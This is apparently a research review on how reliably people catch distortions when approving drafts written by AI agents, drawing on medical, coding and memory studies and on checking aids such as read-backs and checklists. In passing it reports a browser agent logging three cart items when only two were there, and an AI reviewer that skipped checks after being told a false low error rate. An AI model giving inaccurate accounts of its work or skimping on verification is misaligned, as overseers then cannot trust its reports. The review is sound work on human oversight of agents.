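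These results show that witnesses can sign statements that seriously change what they said. They don't show how often people miss such changes, because the researchers compared only the finished statements with the interviews, and the witnesses may have corrected other errors before signing. Some witnesses may also have noticed a mistake but been reluctant to correct a police officer, a reluctance people have less reason to feel with software.

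Officers also have a harder job than an agent does. They have to listen, think of questions and remember answers while producing the statement, whereas an agent can work from a transcript. Officers' error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents make mistakes. The comparison is useful because people signed first-person accounts written in someone else's words.

### Dictated medical notes

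Research on medical dictation can show how many errors each check removes. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared it with all three versions.

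They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a legal case.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the speech recogniser | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (64%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (15%) |
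| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (8%) |

The number of clinically significant errors fell by 91% at the transcriptionist's stage and by 49% at the doctor's. The two percentages aren't a fair comparison of checking skill, because the doctors saw only the errors that a professional had already missed. A speaker approving a message is in a position more like the doctor's, and about half of the significant errors that reached the doctors remained after they signed.

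Some of the remaining errors were easy to see. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank marked with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Other errors left text that looked normal. One doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The recogniser dropped those letters, the transcriptionist didn't restore them, and the doctor signed the note without the "as needed" condition.

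The doctors added information to 27% of the notes and removed some from 17%. But Zhou and colleagues thought some doctors might not have reviewed their notes thoroughly, if at all. They cited earlier research on emergency departments by Goss and others for the claim that clinicians often check notes only superficially.

Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature, and one waited 146 days, but it is unclear how long the doctors spent reading them. The witness experiments suggest that such delays would make errors harder to spot.

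Errors like these have harmed patients. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, describe a case in which "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. In another, a mistake about a tumour's location led to surgery on the wrong site.

Recognition software has improved a lot since 2016, so the first row of the table is now mainly of historical interest. The later rows are more useful but easy to misread. *For the record* correctly cites the fall from 64% to 8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, but transcriptionists produced most of that fall, and an ordinary dictation app doesn't have one.

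### What clinicians change in AI-written notes

With an AI scribe, the clinician usually does all the checking. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 of the AI-written notes in the Davis pilot. Physicians left 143 of them (15%) unchanged, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. The average share of words changed ranged from 2% for one physician to 69% for another.

A reviewer may leave a note unedited because it needs no changes. Physicians had no concerns about most of the notes they evaluated in that pilot, so all 143 unedited notes could have been sound. To know whether the reviewers missed anything, someone would have to compare the signed notes with the recordings, as Zhou and colleagues did.

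*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a 2026 study of 200 encounters, found that clinicians most often changed clinical facts. Edits to orders such as lab tests had a frequency of 40%, edits to symptoms 30%, and edits to language style 7%. Clinicians also changed how certain a diagnosis sounded, so they do notice some certainty distortions. However, their corrections don't show how many similar errors they overlooked.

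*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each completed a note from that draft. Five removed the invented treatment, but the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in. Because the test covered only one error, it is weak evidence of how often reviewers notice distortions.

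The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases, so many of the missing details may not have been important. More serious omissions are a concern because, as *For the record* points out, a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The review also reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, which is longer than most people would spend on an email about a late report.

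### Doctors who sent the wrong reply

In a 2025 experiment, Biro and others gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. Only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

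Some doctors edited a draft without fixing its error. The medical information service epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, which presumably means seven to nine of the 20 doctors for each draft. But 13 to 15 doctors failed to correct each error adequately, so between four and eight edited each draft without adequately correcting it. Some of them may have noticed the error and corrected only part of it.

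The experiment closely resembles an approval step for email, because the doctors were reading a message written to go out in their own name. But they had to judge whether the medical content was right for a fictional patient, which takes knowledge and attention. It should be easier for a speaker to recognise their own meaning, at least when the error is as obvious as the wrong day. The doctors also knew that no real patient would receive the replies, so they may have checked less carefully than usual.

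### Why unused drafts don't settle the question

Results from real clinics seem to contradict the experiment, because clinicians who trusted AI drafts too much would presumably use most of them, and they don't. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several pilots in working clinics, where clinicians used from 12% to about 36% of drafts. In one pilot, led by Afshar, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that drafts almost always needed editing before a clinician sent them.

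Clinicians in these pilots evidently did not approve AI drafts automatically. In another pilot, led by Tai-Seale, doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and sent longer replies. In the examples Hu and colleagues mention, the doctors kept the drafts' pleasantries but rewrote the substance. This is the best evidence that people can stay critical of AI drafts in everyday work.

Clinicians may ignore a draft without having noticed an error in it, because it is too long, has the wrong tone, or answers a message that doesn't need a reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts, but the software wrote one for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. People who ask an agent for an email have already decided to send one, so they will probably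 use far more of their drafts.

The pilots also recorded how much clinicians changed the drafts, not whether they removed the errors. The experiment with planted errors showed that a doctor can improve the greeting and shorten the second paragraph but still send the wrong advice. Similarly, a speaker might change "Dear Priya" to "Hi Priya" but leave in a mistaken promise to deliver on Friday.

### "Looks Fine to Me"

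The most recent of these experiments, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested people who had given an instruction to an AI agent. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

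Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples, and ask the agent questions. They could also reopen the list of requirements at any time. The instructions warned them that passing the checks didn't prove the code was right.

Even so, they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate depended heavily on the task. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. People who rated themselves beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while those who rated themselves advanced fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

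People's confidence was almost no help in telling whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings in these 43 cases averaged 4.12 in the first half of the session and 3.94 in the second, compared with 4.30 and 4.22 when they had fixed the defect. Time spent on the task was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when people caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

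Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified the visible failures, but don't report a separate detection rate or average confidence for those tasks or for the correct code. High detection of visible failures would be expected, because participants couldn't submit their work until it passed the checks.

Most of the people who missed a silent defect had done more than the compulsory check. Participants did at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40 cases they examined something relevant to the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of the 35 cases and fixed the problem in 26. In the remaining five, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't recognise it. Two more fixes came from less targeted checks.

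People fixed 51% of defects after seeing how their first three solutions had performed, up from 28% before. A visible failure may also have made them more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, so the apparent drop could easily be misleading.

The 39% can't serve as an estimate for email. The participants were checking unfamiliar code against somebody else's requirements, while a speaker compares a few sentences with something they just said. But the participants spent several minutes on each task and could test the result, which a speaker can't do with an email. If the draft says "I will" where the speaker said "I'll try", nothing fails and no comment appears, so nearly every distortion in a draft is a silent defect.

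### How many distorted messages get through?

A simple calculation shows what these detection rates could mean over a working day:

> share of messages sent with a distortion = share of drafts with a distortion × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

Suppose 10% of drafts contain a distortion that matters, and reviewers catch and correct 60% of those. Then 4% of messages go out with such a distortion (0.10 × 0.40). Someone who sends 25 messages a day would send an average of one distorted message a day. If the errors fall at random, about 36% of days would have none (0.96²⁵), and some would have two or more.

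Both inputs are assumptions, though the 10% has some support from medicine. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British GPs, 44% of the 141 who used AI note-taking tools said they found errors in 10% to 30% of documents. But about half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant, and the figures include only errors that GPs noticed. Short emails may also have fewer errors than notes of a whole consultation.

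A 60% catch rate is probably optimistic. Doctors corrected about a third of the faulty replies to patients, and programmers fixed 39% of silent defects. Only the witnesses who read their own accounts after a short delay did clearly better, at around 75%. The table shows the average number of distorted messages that would be sent by someone who sends 25 messages a day, under different assumptions.

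| Drafts with a distortion | Reviewers catch 33% | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 a day | 0.2 a day | 0.1 a day |
| 10% | 1.7 a day | 1.0 a day | 0.6 a day |
| 30% | 5.0 a day | 3.0 a day | 1.9 a day |

Within these ranges, a careful reviewer with a poor agent sends more distorted messages than a careless reviewer with a good agent, so the quality of the drafts matters more than how carefully they are checked.

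The calculation also assumes that people check the twenty-fifth draft as carefully as the first, which may not be true. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of "approval fatigue" when an agent keeps asking for permission.

An average catch rate also doesn't show which distortions reviewers miss. Suppose half of all distortions are obvious, such as a wrong name, and reviewers catch 90% of these. The other half are subtle, such as a missing "I'll try", and reviewers catch 30%. The average is still 60%. If 100 of 1,000 drafts contained a distortion, reviewers would miss 5 obvious ones and 35 subtle ones, so seven of every eight distorted messages sent would contain a subtle one.

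## Why are small distortions hard to notice?

A reviewer can read a draft carefully and still not notice that "I'll try" is missing. Most current products don't show the spoken words beside the draft, so the reviewer has to compare it with their memory of the request, which may no longer include the word that changed.

### What memory keeps

In a 1967 experiment, 96 people listened to recorded passages. After each passage, they heard a test sentence and judged whether it was identical to one in the passage or slightly different. When the test came right after the original sentence, they detected every kind of change well. After 80 more syllables of speech, they still noticed most changes in meaning, but they were close to guessing when only the form had changed, for example from active to passive.

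The reviewer of the Priya draft faces a similar delay. About 55 syllables of speaking and reading, plus the time the agent takes to write, separate "try" in the request from "will" in the draft.

Speakers notice a change in meaning only if they remember the original meaning in enough detail. "I'll try" and "I will" differ in meaning, but a speaker who remembers only "report, Friday" will find that both versions match. Research on memory for prose found that people are worse at remembering words only loosely tied to a clause, such as hedges, intensifiers and conjunctions. "Basically" and "as long as" belong to this group. "Try" is a verb, so people may remember it a little longer.

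People can also remember a statement as stronger than it was. In *Remembering pragmatic inferences*, Chan and McDermott describe people who heard that a flimsy shelf "weakened" under the weight of some books. Many later remembered hearing that it broke, and often picked "broke" even when they had to choose between the two words. Someone who said "basically done" might remember saying "done", and then see nothing wrong with the message "The report is complete". This is a prediction, because the people in the experiments were remembering someone else's sentence.

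*The Verbatim Access Effect* (Siegel, Zehr and colleagues, 2018) found that people can remember a meaning that contradicts the speaker's words. During a word-recognition task, a recorded guide told participants, "I'm not suggesting that you're responding too slowly", then said that first answers were important. A few minutes later, 65% of those without a transcript agreed that the guide had said they were too slow, compared with 50% of those who could read one. In a later experiment, a third of the participants had forgotten the wording, and they typically replaced it with what the guide had implied. Telling participants to think carefully about exactly what the guide had said made no difference.

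A reviewer may be right, though, to remember the implied meaning. The guide's sentence did imply that people were slow, and a faithful draft should convey what the speaker meant. Forgetting the exact wording does harm only when the wording affects how forceful the message is, as "try" does.

A reviewer may also forget a negative in the original instruction. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) cite earlier findings that people who process a statement of the form "not X" tend to lose the "not" and remember X. A human assistant who reviews the Priya draft for a manager might remember only that the manager mentioned a big apology. The manager is less likely to make this mistake because they know how they feel about the delay.

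There is also evidence that hedging helps memory. *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012) reports experiments on how people recall quantities they heard in spontaneous speech. Listeners often left out hedged details when they retold a conversation, but when they answered questions alone, they remembered a detail better if it had been hedged. So a speaker may clearly remember that Friday was uncertain, although the experiments tested listeners and measured memory for the hedged detail, not for the hedge.

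People remember their own speech better than other people's. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) recorded 60 five-minute conversations between two people while a third sat nearby playing computer chess. After watching a 20-minute video, all three took a surprise test in which they wrote down everything they could recall. The researchers gave credit for the gist.

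| Role in the conversation | Ideas recalled | Recalled ideas credited to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| The person who expressed the idea | 30% | 96.5% |
| The person they were talking to | 23% | 96.1% |
| The overhearer | 12% | 90.0% |

Speakers therefore failed to produce about 70% of their own ideas, even in rough form. But a five-minute conversation contained about 221 ideas and the Priya request contains six, so the figures apply more to someone who talks for several minutes about a landlord than to someone who dictates two sentences.

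### Errors that fit the sentence

People overlook errors even when they know the right answer. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the experiments that first demonstrated this, by Erickson and Mattson in 1981. Participants gave the expected answer to 52.3% of such questions, despite a warning that some might be impossible to answer.

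People miss the wrong name only if it is plausible. The illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, and later research found that it was stronger when the wrong name was closer in meaning or sound to the right one. One explanation is that readers compare only some parts of a sentence with what they know, and accept the whole sentence if enough of those parts match.

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss distortions because they aren't trying. In four experiments with 914 participants, they used multiple-choice questions that always included an option to choose if the question was impossible. In one experiment, some participants gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12 extra. On average, they fell for 40% of the distorted questions, while participants with no money at stake fell for 48%.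 Ignorance also explained little, since in another experiment, removing the questions for which a participant didn't know the correct name lowered the rate only from 54% to 52%.

Speech recognition and language models both tend to make errors that look plausible. In the Priya draft, the error most likely to go unnoticed is "The report is complete". The report is the right subject and is nearly finished, and an email announcing its delivery would normally say that it was complete. Nobody has tested whether speakers miss errors like this one. Findings from trivia questions may not apply, because those questions draw on facts people learned years ago, whereas the speaker may have been working on the report that morning.

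Readers also take in more detail about what the text emphasises. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), people read a short passage twice and tried to spot whether a word had changed. In one passage, police arrested a man with a hat, and "hat" became "cap" on the second reading. People noticed such changes more often if the previous sentence had raised the question of which man was in trouble. When "hat" became "dog", they usually noticed regardless of the previous sentence. In a 2007 follow-up that tracked eye movements, readers spent longer on a changed word only when the text emphasised it. Otherwise, their eye movements showed no sign that they had registered the change.

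*Enhancement and suppression effects resulting from information structuring in sentences* (Sanford, Price and Sanford, 2009) reports similar results when people heard the passages. Emphasising one part of a sentence strengthened memory for that part and weakened it for the rest. In the Priya request, "Thursday, no, Friday" draws attention to the day, but nothing draws the same attention to "try" or "basically". Another prediction, then, is that the speaker would probably notice if the draft said Thursday but might miss a change to either of those words.

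One-word changes aren't always hard to notice. In *Change detection*, a similar experiment in which "flower" might become "plant" or "rose", people who read both sentences in English noticed nearly all the changes. Bilingual participants, who read the second sentence in French, noticed more changes when the word was in focus. Someone who gives an instruction in one language and approves a draft in another may therefore be more likely to miss a subtle change.

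The task in all these reading experiments was easier than reviewing a draft, because participants were looking for a change and the rest of the passage stayed the same. An agent rewrites nearly everything. "Sorry it's late" becomes "I sincerely apologise for the delay", "her" becomes "you", and the agent adds a greeting. Because the reviewer expects the words to differ, a difference doesn't alert them to a mistake, and they have to decide which of a dozen changes altered the meaning.

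### Accepting the words as one's own

A reviewer may notice a phrase and still approve it because it seems like something they would say. The best-known evidence is a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

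In a 2014 study by Lind and colleagues, participants named colours aloud while wearing headphones. As they spoke, the researchers sometimes played them a recording of their own voice saying a different colour. When the timing was right, about two-thirds of the swaps went undetected, and people usually felt that they had said the inserted word themselves. The researchers concluded that speakers partly work out what they have said by listening to themselves. If so, a speaker might also work out what they meant by reading the agent's draft.

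That conclusion goes well beyond what a colour-naming task shows. The participants had no message of their own to convey, since the screen determined the right answer, and the swapped Swedish words for grey and green begin with the same sounds. People are also only weakly committed to a preference between two unfamiliar faces. In the experiments on altered witness statements, participants had facts to check the text against, and they caught about three-quarters of the changes within half an hour.

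The contrast suggests that people are most likely to adopt words on matters they hadn't settled. In the Priya draft, that would be the offer of a call. The speaker never thought about a call, so they remember nothing that contradicts the offer, and they can easily justify it because a call would be polite and Priya might have questions. They are less likely to adopt the heavy apology, because they had asked for a light one. But they hadn't chosen the words of the apology, and might decide that "sincerely" was just how people apologise in emails. Both predictions are untested.

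People can also later mistake another person's words for their own, which Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) call cryptomnesia in their review of research on memory for conversation. After approving the draft, the speaker might believe that they had offered the call. The experiment with the chess players suggests that such mistakes are uncommon after a short delay, since speakers correctly identified who had said something 96.5% of the time. But its participants were keeping track of other people, and a draft written as "I" doesn't show that anyone else chose the words.

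### Omissions leave nothing to check

A reviewer who sees an offer of a call in the draft can ask, "Did I say that?" But nothing in the draft reminds the reviewer of the missing condition about Sam, so they have to remember it unaided and then notice that it isn't there.

Psychologists distinguish free recall, which is producing something from memory without a prompt, from recognition, which is judging whether something in front of you is familiar. According to Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, people freely recall between none and 20% of the ideas in a conversation after delays of minutes to weeks. In one experiment with a five-minute delay, the average was 10%, and the best of 128 participants recalled 40%. Yet people can tell an exact transcript from a paraphrase. The details are still in memory, but people need a precise cue to retrieve them.

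Research on recall and recognition implies that reviewers should miss more omissions than additions. A direct test of this inference would plant equal numbers of both in drafts, match them for importance and count how many of each type reviewers caught. The medical evidence doesn't settle the question, because doctors who don't notice an omission don't report it.

Reading a draft that mentions the report, the apology and Friday may even make it harder for Sam to remember the item it leaves out. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe research in which talking about some parts of a shared event, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, made the undiscussed parts harder to recall. But that research concerned conversations about major events, and a few seconds' reading may have no such effect.

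Additions can also be hard to catch. In a 1979 experiment that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin cite, only 56% of the statements that people attributed to their conversation partner were accurate. The most common mistakes included inferences that nobody had stated. An addition that the speaker could easily have implied may therefore feel familiar, so "I will send it by the end of Friday" would be harder to reject than "I will bring cake".

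The missing condition is probably the hardest error to notice in the Priya draft. The speaker might still notice it if they had been thinking about Sam all morning, but they are more likely to miss it if the condition was a passing thought they mentioned once.

### Trust after a run of good drafts

These difficulties get worse when the reviewer succumbs to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Mitchell and colleagues, who review existing research but report no experiment of their own, connect this bias with anchoring: people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Speakers always see the agent's draft before they have written a version themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that users treat ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. But a fluent draft isn't necessarily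 faithful, since "I will send it to you on Friday" reads more smoothly than the promise the speaker made.

The same paper describes what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more work a system does, the less practice and awareness the human operator has when something goes wrong. Someone who no longer writes their own emails may find it harder to notice when a sentence commits them to too much. This loss of skill probably takes months or years, and most of the evidence for it comes from fields such as aviation, medicine and programming.

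Evidence that a run of good drafts makes people check less is weak. The coding experiment showed signs of this effect, but in too few cases to rely on.

There is reason to expect the effect, though, because reviewers never learn about the errors they miss. Suppose 10% of an agent's drafts contain a distortion. A reviewer who catches 60% of them sees an error in 6% of drafts. If they get used to the agent and start catching only 20%, they see an error in 2%. The agent seems three times as reliable, although it hasn't changed, and this gives the reviewer another reason to relax.

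Checking less can also be sensible. Suppose a careful check takes 30 seconds and catches 60% of distortions. If 10% of drafts are distorted, a reviewer catches one distortion in about every 17 checks, or roughly eight minutes of checking. If only 2% are distorted, it takes about 83 checks, or 42 minutes. Few people would spend 42 minutes to prevent one over-formal apology, but many would to prevent one unauthorised offer to a client. Trust becomes a bias when the agent seems reliable only because the reviewer missed its errors, or when the reviewer extends trust earned on lunch plans to contracts.

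Unlike the other causes, reliance doesn't make one kind of error harder to notice than another. It could hide anything in the Priya draft, even "sincerely", which the speaker would otherwise have a good chance of spotting. People who skim are probably most likely to miss the last sentence, which in this draft offers a call. It begins "Please let me know if", like the end of many emails that nobody needs to read closely.

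### What only the speaker knows

A speaker is better placed to check a draft than much of the research above suggests. In most of the memory experiments, people recalled someone else's sentences, and in the Moses experiments they answered trivia questions. A speaker checking a draft chose what to say a few seconds earlier and had a reason for saying it. They know whether Sam is reliable, whether Priya is easily offended and whether "basically done" meant an hour's work or a week's. An outside checker, human or software, would have to guess these things. In the conversation experiment, the chess players were about a metre from the people talking but later recalled only 12% of the ideas, less than half as many as the speakers did.

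Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin note that people remember jokes and out-of-place remarks better than routine content, and other research on conversation found that people remember an utterance better if they hesitated while saying it. A speaker who said something rude about the landlord will probably notice if the draft leaves it out, and one who said "um" before "basically done" might be slightly more likely to notice if the draft changes that phrase.

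Knowing what they meant helps speakers most with errors of fact. A speaker who means Friday can see that "Tuesday" is wrong without remembering what they said. Whether they notice a change in the strength of a promise depends on how clearly they had thought about it. Someone who said "I'll try" because Sam has let them down twice this month has a definite reason to object to "I will". But a speaker who used the phrase out of habit may never have decided how firm the promise should be. They will find nothing in the draft that contradicts their intention, though Priya will still expect the report on Friday.

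## What makes checking a draft work better?

An agent could ask the speaker how firm the promise to Priya should be. Someone who had said "I'll try" out of habit would then have to decide, and would have a reason to object if the draft misstated it. Designers have built or proposed many such aids. People often say they like them, but they can like an aid and feel surer of their decisions while still sending as many distorted messages as before.

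### Questions before the draft

*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* tested a system called ResQ, which helps people reply to formal emails. A language model, GPT-4o, finds each point in the incoming email that needs an answer and turns it into a multiple-choice question. If a manager asks someone to join a committee, for example, ResQ asks whether they accept and offers "yes" and "no". Users can also write their own answers or skip questions. The model then drafts the reply.

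Twelve people in Japan replied to six emails with ResQ, six by writing their own instructions for the model, and six without AI. They were most efficient and reported the lowest workload with ResQ. However, the researchers defined efficiency as characters in the finished email per second of work, so a padded reply would score better than a short one that took the same time.

Eighteen other people rated the emails on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how well a reply dealt with what the sender had asked for, which come closest to measuring omissions, averaged 5.19 without AI, 5.68 with written instructions and 5.88 with ResQ. Overall quality was significantly higher with ResQ than without AI, but not significantly higher than with written instructions. The experiment is good evidence that questions save effort, but only weak evidence that they make drafts more faithful, because the researchers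 didn't count errors.

Participants also felt less in control of the text and less like its author. In a five-day trial with eight other people, one said the questions helped them stop overlooking requests in long emails. Another said they sometimes couldn't remember what they had discussed with their professor by email. If picking options weakens people's memory of what they meant, questions could make the draft harder to check.

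ResQ takes its questions from an email that someone else wrote. For a spoken request, the agent must work out what the speaker left open. Given "Tell the client we'll fix it," it should ask who pays and what the deadline is, but agents tend not to ask about missing limits like these. Models may also choose the wrong question or none at all. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and wrote to her clinic about constant nausea. The AI draft told her that the medicine might require a change of diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

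### A checklist that raised confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the agent's standard display, which lists its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Participants found it long-winded and missed small errors that changed the result. In one task, they used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed but still didn't get the right answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant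 believed the log, but the cart held only two.

The second study compared three designs for summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People also took the longest with the list, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the difference in results. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

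For the third study, the researchers added the list to the standard display and linked each item to the evidence. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | With requirements and assumptions |
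|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the published averages. People caught the same number of errors with either display. Accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two correct answers that they had wrongly rejected with the standard display. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance. The evidence that people became more confident when they were wrong is somewhat stronger, but still weak.

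The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers created them by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a step the agent wrongly recorded as done got a green tick. An email checklist would have the same weakness if the agent that wrote "I will" also decided whether that promise matched the request.

The assumptions seem more promising. Participants praised them and sometimes used them to find errors. An email agent could list "Friday means 11 December" as an assumption, which would show the speaker that the agent chose the date and give them a chance to change it.

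### The spoken words beside the draft

It is better to check a draft against the speaker's own words than against the agent's account of them. In the experiment with the recorded guide, having a transcript made people less likely to misremember what the guide had said, but half of those who could read one still misremembered it. Evidently, many people don't read a transcript or don't take in the wording.

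People can check items against a source quickly if the source is easy to open. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026), two staff members reviewed 507 findings that an agent had collected about the careers of ten medical researchers. Each finding had its own row, and the reviewers opened its source before they accepted, edited or rejected it. They typically took 14 minutes per researcher, or roughly 19 seconds per finding.

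The two reviewers often disagreed, though. Of the 93 findings that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 31. Some disputes were about whether an activity counted as an achievement, which a source alone can't settle. Arvan and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so nobody knows how many the reviewers missed.

A transcript also doesn't help if the speech recogniser got the words wrong. If it turned "can't" into "can", the transcript and the draft will match, but both will be wrong. A button that plays the original recording would let the speaker catch the error. Audio also helps software avoid adding errors to a correct transcript.

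Software could also highlight anything in the draft that has no source in the request, such as the offer of a call, so that the reviewer doesn't have to sort through a dozen harmless changes of wording. But reviewers may assume that the software has already checked any text it doesn't highlight. To test this, researchers could plant some additions that the software fails to highlight, and measure whether people catch fewer of them than they would without highlighting.

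### Reading back only what others will rely on

Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can catch a misheard altitude. A nurse who takes a drug order by phone writes it down and reads it back to the doctor. In both cases, the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant and can hear what the other person understood. Repeating instructions this way suits short lists of exact details.

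An agent could read back only the commitments, names, dates and amounts in a draft. For the flawed email to Priya, it might say, "You promise to send Priya the report on Friday, with no conditions. You also offer her a call." The speaker can then recognise that "with no conditions" is wrong, instead of having to recall Sam unaided.

The read-back has to be short. Witnesses caught far fewer changes when someone else read their whole statement to them than when they read it aloud themselves. The read-back also has to describe the draft, not the transcript, because Priya will receive the draft.

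The phone agents that Ray and Barres tested succeeded more often when told exactly how to confirm each value, which is direct evidence that confirming details reduces errors. But the instructions also covered spelling, so reading values back may not explain all of the improvement. The callers were also simulated, so they couldn't get bored and say "yes" to everything. Checking also doesn't help if the agent mishandles the answer, as these agents usually did when they checked a wrong value with the caller.

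### A second reader with access to the source

Another AI model could check the draft before the speaker sees it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with short financial briefs, each containing nine figures about three companies. Some briefs had one wrong figure, such as a number with two digits swapped or a number from the wrong period. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Lijo gave it 25 faulty briefs at each of four limits on lookups.

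| Lookups allowed | Faulty briefs caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The results with no lookups and with nine are unsurprising. A brief counted as caught only if the reviewer replaced the wrong figure with the right one, which it could hardly do without looking anything up, and nine lookups covered every line. With one lookup, the reviewer did better than a random choice, which would have hit the faulty line about 15% of the time, so it had some sense of which figures looked suspicious.

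In another test, the reviewer could choose how much to check. When Lijo told it that 3% of the briefs were faulty, although the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. As a result, 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, none did. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help, since in 26 of 40 reviews it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed the error, it fixed the brief.

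When a request is short, a second reader can compare all of it with the draft every time, instead of deciding whether a check is needed. The Priya request, for example, has only 37 words. The comparison is harder to judge than one between accounts, where a figure is either right or wrong. People often disagree about whether a rewrite has changed how certain a sentence sounds, and a model will sometimes judge this wrongly. Lijo's experiment also tested only one reviewer model, and only on planted errors.

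### When is a check worth the time?

A check takes time whether or not it finds anything. Lijo's model of this trade-off starts from the idea that longer checks find more errors, but each extra minute adds less than the one before:

> chance of finding an error that is there = 1 − e^(−checking time ÷ average time to find an error)

If finding an error takes 30 seconds on average, a 30-second check finds 63% of errors and a one-minute check finds 86%. The reviewer should stop when another second of checking costs more time than it is likely to save. This gives two further formulas:

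> break-even error rate = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − time to fix it)

> best checking time = average time to find an error × ln(error rate ÷ break-even error rate)

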